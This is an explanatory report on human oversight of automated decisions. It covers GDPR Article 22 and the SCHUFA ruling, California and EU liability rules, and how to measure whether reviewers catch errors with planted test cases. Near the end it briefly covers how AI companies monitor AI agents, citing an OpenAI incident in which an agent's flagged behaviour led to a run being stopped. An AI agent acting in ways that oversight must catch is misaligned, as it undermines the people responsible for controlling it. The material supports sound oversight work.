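Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

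An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union restricted a related workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

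The court considered three conditions: there has to be a decision, it has to be solely automated, and it has to affect the person significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which was automated. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The score therefore played "a determining role", and producing it was itself an automated decision.

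Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA could have refused to give one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because it generally didn't have the information. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people don't have to object before the protection applies.

The judgment depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score, but a safeguard depends on whether the bank relies on the score when the score is right. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Approving ten of them at random could make it appear less dependent on the score, but its decisions would be no more careful. A loan officer who studies every file, meanwhile, might agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. The judgment also doesn't settle how much work a person must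 do before a decision stops being solely automated.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the larger package. The digital rights group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (EDRi, 2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. In August 2026, White & Case described the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation, so the existing text remains in force.

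California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A human counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

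The requirement to analyse the output would exclude an employee who approves everything without reading it. But a conscientious reviewer who misses most of the errors would still qualify, because the definition covers what reviewers do, not how many errors they catch. A business with a qualifying reviewer also avoids the rules on automated decisions, so it has an incentive to describe its reviewers' work generously.

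### Who pays for a defective AI

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

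A mistake by the reviewer doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a defective AI misses a bleed, a careless radiologist agrees with it, and the patient suffers €100,000 in damage. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. This gives the manufacturer less to gain from using a human reviewer to take the blame.

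Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the manufacturer still controls the software. It's harder to say when an unchanged AI becomes defective because the patients have changed. A court would have to decide what safety people were entitled to expect, and whether the manufacturer should have warned the hospital or supplied an update.

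Compensation under the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A customer can't use it to recover savings she lost because a fraud model classified a fraudulent account as legitimate. She has to rely on payment law, her contract with the bank, or proof that somebody was negligent.

### Human judgement over weapons

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. The January 2023 version of US Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing and training, and some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

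The "appropriate" level of human judgement can differ between a missile attack and a sky full of friendly aircraft, a distinction the Patriot crews of 2003 needed. That flexibility also makes it hard to prove that a commander allowed too little judgement. The testing and training duties are more specific, and they fall on people who have months to act rather than on a crew with seconds.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

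*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies provide little protection while making it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, officials can blame the front-line employee instead of the decision to use the algorithm.

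The argument depends on what would happen without the rule. If a city would otherwise drop the algorithm, an ineffective reviewer makes things worse by allowing it to go ahead. If the city would otherwise run it without review, even a weak reviewer may prevent some harm. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did correct some of their tool's wrong scores, so oversight is sometimes effective.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency could proceed only after the public had a chance to review the evidence. This requirement avoids much of his own objection, since an agency could no longer count a reviewer as a safeguard just because she exists.

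Such evidence can go out of date along with the AI. Reviewers who caught 80% of planted errors last year may catch far fewer after a new scam appears, so the duty would have to include regular retesting. Smaller organisations could struggle to afford this, but they might share test cases or avoid uses they can't test.

Some scholars would move responsibility away from the reviewer altogether. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II says that American regulators and hospitals both leave part of the checking to clinicians, who become the final safeguard by default. He would have developers test whether an AI works safely with minimal supervision, and experts check random samples after approval. He also thinks hospitals that keep clinicians in the process should give them limited, clearly defined roles.

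Price told the University of Michigan Law School that explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking its accuracy are different jobs. A hospital that asks for "human oversight" without saying which job it means can't tell whether the clinician has failed. He also pointed out that a tool meant for places without an eye specialist loses its value if it needs one to check every answer.

An AI that has been tested to work alone can still fail when conditions change. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. It would have passed a test at that hospital alone. Price's random checks after approval would then have to catch such failures, because he no longer expects clinicians to do so.

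### Who must act when the risk changes after approval?

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform over time. Banks and other regulated financial institutions fulfil the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

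The duty to suspend use of the AI applies only when a hospital has reason to suspect a problem. A hospital that compares the AI's results with later diagnoses may find one within weeks, while a hospital that doesn't may have nothing to report and can keep using the AI in good faith. The monitoring duty is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the provider's instructions. If those mention only crashes and error messages, a hospital could follow them fully and still miss a gradual decline in the AI's performance.

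Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough for most Pix complaints, which customers have 80 days to make, but too short to compare this winter's patients with last winter's. A log of the AI's output may also omit what the reviewer decided or what happened to the patient.

Older systems are a larger gap. Under the 2026 amendments, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. An unchanged model can therefore remain exempt even if the patients or applicants it assesses change completely. The exemption also gives organisations a reason to avoid a major redesign, even though the change in risk may require one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

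The information needed to notice a change is usually spread over several organisations.

| What changes | Who holds the evidence | Who can act quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital starts treating different patients | The hospital, in its patient records and later diagnoses | The hospital, by restricting or suspending the AI |
| Criminals invent a new scam | Victims, their banks and the banks that received the money | Each bank, by changing its rule or capping transfers |
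| An update introduces new errors | The developer, in its tests, and reviewers at all its customers | The developer, by withdrawing the update, or a customer, by returning to the old version |
| A data feed breaks | The organisation that runs the feed | Its engineers, or whoever can switch to the fallback |

A developer with 50 hospital customers could notice a fault that looks like chance at each hospital, but only if the hospitals send it their results. Hospitals may hesitate to share them because of patient privacy or because the results could later appear in a lawsuit. The developer may not want to tell 50 customers about a weakness that one of them has found. A similar problem arises in banking, since third parties supply about half of the AI systems that British financial firms rate as highly material.

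Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the link between a reviewer and a machine. Professionals learn from colleagues, from developers and from the people their decisions affect. She suggests that AI may weaken some of these relationships, because someone with a confident answer on the screen has less reason to ask a colleague. This would matter most at the start of a change, when two analysts at neighbouring desks each have an odd case.

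Contracts can settle some of this in advance. A hospital can require the developer to announce updates, pass on faults that other customers report, and provide the data needed to check the AI's results. In return, the hospital can agree to send back outcomes and overrides without patients' names. The contract should also name the person at each organisation who receives warnings and can suspend the system, because when a warning goes to a general mailbox, everyone may assume somebody else is dealing with it.

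## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch errors?

An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing planted cases, whose correct answers it knows, into their normal work. Airports test their baggage screeners this way. The override rate, which is how often reviewers overrule the AI, is easier to collect because the software usually records it, but on its own it is very little evidence of whether reviewers catch errors.

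### Why a low override rate can mean two things

Suppose reviewers at two fraud desks each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations.

| | First desk | Second desk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 36 | 30 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 14 | 20 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left in the final decisions | 18 | 190 |

The first desk has a good AI and attentive reviewers, while the second has a poor AI and reviewers who let most of the errors through. A manager who sees only the 5% figure can't tell which kind of desk she runs.

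The override rate becomes more useful once the organisation has measured the AI's error rate separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI models build and test, points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. But an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't show that a reviewer catches errors, because the reviewer can override as often as the AI is wrong and still pick the wrong cases.

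### Figures that do inform

The most direct measure is the catch rate on wrong advice, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. It is 90% at the first desk and 15% at the second. The organisation should also measure the wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject, so planted cases should include both correct and wrong advice.

The organisation should also compare the joint result with the results of the AI alone and of people alone. The AI's result is easy to calculate from its stored recommendations once the outcomes are known. For people alone, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided.

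For a changing risk, the time from a change to its discovery matters as much as any of these rates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes timing each step until somebody has fixed the problem. It cites an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

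Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flaws across all of an AI's activity, including the part that no person normally sees. For example, a bank might plant 100 frauds among its payments. If the model flags 70 and analysts catch 63 of those, the analysts' catch rate is 90%, but the bank has missed 37 frauds. Testing only the analysts would not reveal the 30 that the model failed to flag.

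Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with an AI agent, separates how careful people thought they were, what they did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. The distinction matters because a reviewer can feel thorough and open every file but still miss the defect.

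### How airports plant weapons

Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns and bombs that almost never appear. Threat image projection software inserts fictional ones. Usually it merges a stored image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's real bag. Another version shows a stored image of a whole bag with a weapon inside, which works only where the screener can't see the real bags.

If the screener reports the fictional weapon, she gets a message that it was a test, and if she lets it pass, she gets a message that she missed it. If she reports something when the software had inserted nothing, a message tells her so, and she knows to take the alarm seriously. The software stores the results under her name.

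The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK has kept in amended form, sets out the detailed rules. Screeners must get no hint that a test image is coming. For the tests to count as their regular training, the library must hold at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles, photographed from various angles. Supervisors evaluate each screener every six months and use the results to plan further training.

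*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fictional weapons inserted into X-ray images of bags. At many airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

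People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may likewise miss a larger share of an AI's errors when it is seldom wrong, although fraud analysis is less purely visual than a search for weapons.

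*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell rare targets from other objects about as well as common ones, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a rare one. This shift was large, though probably somewhat smaller than the pooled average, because small studies tended to report the biggest effects.

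Feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Threat image projection avoids this because screeners get no message when they correctly pass an ordinary bag.

Planted cases can make targets seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. Students found more of the original Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 planted images that all contained a T. This raised the share of images with a target to 25%, far more than would be practical in a bank or hospital.

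The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a later experiment, 81 students searched for two different letters, and 80% of the planted images contained the same one. Students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another of the experiments, eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often in planted images, which may explain the difference.

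Other studies give less support for using planted cases to improve detection, so these cases are easier to justify as a way to measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in earlier experiments helped. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

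### Keeping the library current

Testing screeners with images of old weapons shows only whether they can find old weapons. The European rules require the authorities to check that image libraries are up to date and that the projected threats are realistic and relevant. For classroom training, the rules allow a selection that combines the images screeners miss most often with images of recently captured threat articles. A fraud desk could choose its planted cases in the same way.

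Britain's Department for Transport updated its list of approved libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2024), again in April and July 2026. These updates concern software approvals, so they don't show how quickly images of a newly discovered weapon reach screeners.

### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose a desk plants wrong advice in 60 cases in a month, and its reviewers catch 48. The catch rate is 80%, but another 60 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 88%, so a result of 75% the next month would not show that anything has changed.

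Finding a real fall takes many more cases. If the true catch rate drops from *p* to *q*, the number of planted cases needed in each period is roughly:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (known as 80% power). For a fall from 80% to 65%, the formula gives 135, and a more exact version gives 138. The desk needs a sample of that size before the change and another after it.

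Reviewers at the invented fraud desk read 300 alerts a day. If three of those are planted cases with wrong advice, it takes 46 working days to review 138 planted cases. A clinic that reads 40 scans a day and plants one in every 100 would need 345 working days to reach the same number for each period. By then, its patients, its AI and some of its staff may have changed.

The estimates are even less precise for individual analysts. If ten analysts share the 138 cases, each sees about 14. An analyst who catches 11 of 14 has a rate of 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 92%. A ranking of analysts based on so few cases would mostly reflect chance.

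A small team can choose to look only for large falls in the share of errors it catches. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 39 cases in each period. If a long record has established that the team catches 80%, it can compare new results with that fixed figure, and then needs about 63 cases to detect a fall to 65%. Several clinics could also pool their results if they use similar cases and the same AI.

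Another option is to give every reviewer 60 test cases in one afternoon. This shows what reviewers can do when they know they are being tested, but not how closely they look during routine work. In either kind of test, the cases have to vary, because 60 versions of one scam show little more than whether reviewers recognise that scam.

### Objections to planted cases

Reviewers may recognise when they are being tested. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with fictional weapons. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in trays but only 8% of those showing bags. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and some lay where no terrorist would put them.

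The airport's catch rate of 88% therefore probably overstates the share of real weapons that screeners would find. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the fictional weapons also tend to do well in a separate certification test. A bank can make its planted payments more convincing by copying real account histories. It can also ask analysts afterwards which cases they suspected were planted, and replace the ones they identified correctly.

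Reviewing planted cases also takes time from real ones. At the invented desk, three planted cases a day would displace three reviews in band C, which save about 38 in total. That is a small loss for the desk, but it might not be for a hospital ward with one doctor on duty.

The more serious risk is that a planted case has real effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of a human checkpoint becomes an incident if a failed test can change the live system. Whatever the reviewer decides, a planted payment must not move money, and a planted scan must not enter a patient's record.

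Staff may feel that planted cases are meant to trick them. The employer can reduce this by telling them that such cases exist, revealing each one straight after the decision, and using the results for training before anything else. Becker and colleagues mention earlier research in which baggage screeners said the fictional weapons made their work more engaging. Punishing every miss would give analysts a reason to block too many payments, which would show up in the wrongful override rate.

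When a risk is changing, the main objection to planted cases is that they test only known threats. Suppose that, of the 60 planted cases, reviewers caught 42 of the 45 familiar scams and 6 of the 15 new ones. The overall catch rate is still 80%, but it is 93% for familiar scams and 40% for new ones. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that frequent tests with familiar scams could even draw reviewers' attention towards those scams.

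Recent near misses help keep the tests current. If an analyst almost releases a fraudulent payment on Monday, the desk can change the names and amounts, keep the AI's wrong advice, and plant the case with her colleagues the following week. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists near-miss reports among the signs of whether human review actually works. But a near miss is an error that somebody caught, so the desk should also use frauds that nobody noticed until the victim complained.

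A few colleagues who know how criminals work could invent a scam new to the bank and plant several examples over a week. The exercise would test whether analysts reject the payments, and whether anyone notices that the payments are connected and warns the others. It shows how analysts respond to a scam they didn't expect, though it can't cover a threat that nobody has imagined.

New cases make the catch rate difficult to compare over time, because a harder set lowers the rate even when reviewers are as good as before. The desk should report familiar and new cases separately and keep the difficulty of the familiar set steady. It also shouldn't show reviewers the same case too often. If a system uses complete stored bag images, the European rules require it to avoid, as far as reasonably possible, showing a screener the same image twice within 12 months.

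### Turning results into action

Before an organisation sees the test results, it should decide which results will trigger action. Otherwise, it can easily find a reason to wait another month. It doesn't need proof that reviewers have got worse before it acts, as long as the first response takes little time or money.

Suppose the desk looks at its planted cases in batches of 20 and raises an alarm when reviewers miss at least eight.

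| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm in each batch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 87% |

With three planted cases a day, a batch takes about seven working days. False alarms would come roughly once a year, and a fall to 65% would set off the alarm after about 17 working days on average. The desk could first respond by quickly planting another 20 cases and having a second analyst check a sample of recent decisions. If the second batch is also bad, the desk needs a stronger response, which depends on what else has changed.

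| What the figures show | Likely problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more cases of one type | They don't recognise it | Reroute those cases to analysts who do, and show the others examples |
| Reviewers miss more of everything, and the queue is growing | They have too little time | Add staff, or send them fewer cases |
| The joint result is worse than the unassisted baseline | The AI's advice does more harm than good | Suspend the AI and use the fallback |
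| Wrongful overrides rise but the catch rate doesn't | Reviewers have become too suspicious | Show them how their recent overrides turned out |

An organisation can't decide when to suspend the AI from the catch rate alone. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 1 in 100 of all its recommendations is wrong and gets through. If the AI's error rate doubles to 10% and the catch rate falls to 65%, that rises to 3.5 in 100. Each change might look tolerable to someone tracking only that figure, so somebody has to track the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

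An organisation that suspends its AI also needs a fallback. A radiology department may be able to spend a week reading scans more slowly without the AI, but a bank would need a rule such as the temporary cap on transfers.

An organisation can also set a limit on how long cases wait for review, and call in more reviewers or stop the AI when the oldest unread case passes that limit. This requires no planted cases. According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI agents' activity a week. At that pace, they would take almost two years to clear an incident that produced 5,000 warnings, though they could presumably speed up in an emergency.

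### Standards for measuring oversight

There is no generally accepted test of human oversight of AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a 2024 framework for effective oversight did not empirically validate a universal test. The paper recommends stating what the reviewer is supposed to achieve and deciding in advance what observation would show that they achieve it.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard to accompany the oversight duties in the EU AI Act. The British standards body, BSI, lists the draft as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dated 30 July 2026. According to the abstract in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will give terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A hospital that buys a system would still have to find out how well its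 own doctors catch errors.

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on when human intervention counts as meaningful under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, beyond those the algorithm used. Like California's definition of human involvement, this requirement covers what reviewers do but doesn't address how many errors they catch.

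Some researchers want human review to be tested like any other control. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, calls for directly evaluating when human review happens, how well it works and how it fails. Pistillo and colleagues propose that American officials develop a reporting standard for AI companies, which could include the share of planted flaws that both software and people miss. They point out that American clinical laboratories must already test samples without being told the known results, or face sanctions.

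AI companies have begun to test their monitoring software with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review its warnings. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.
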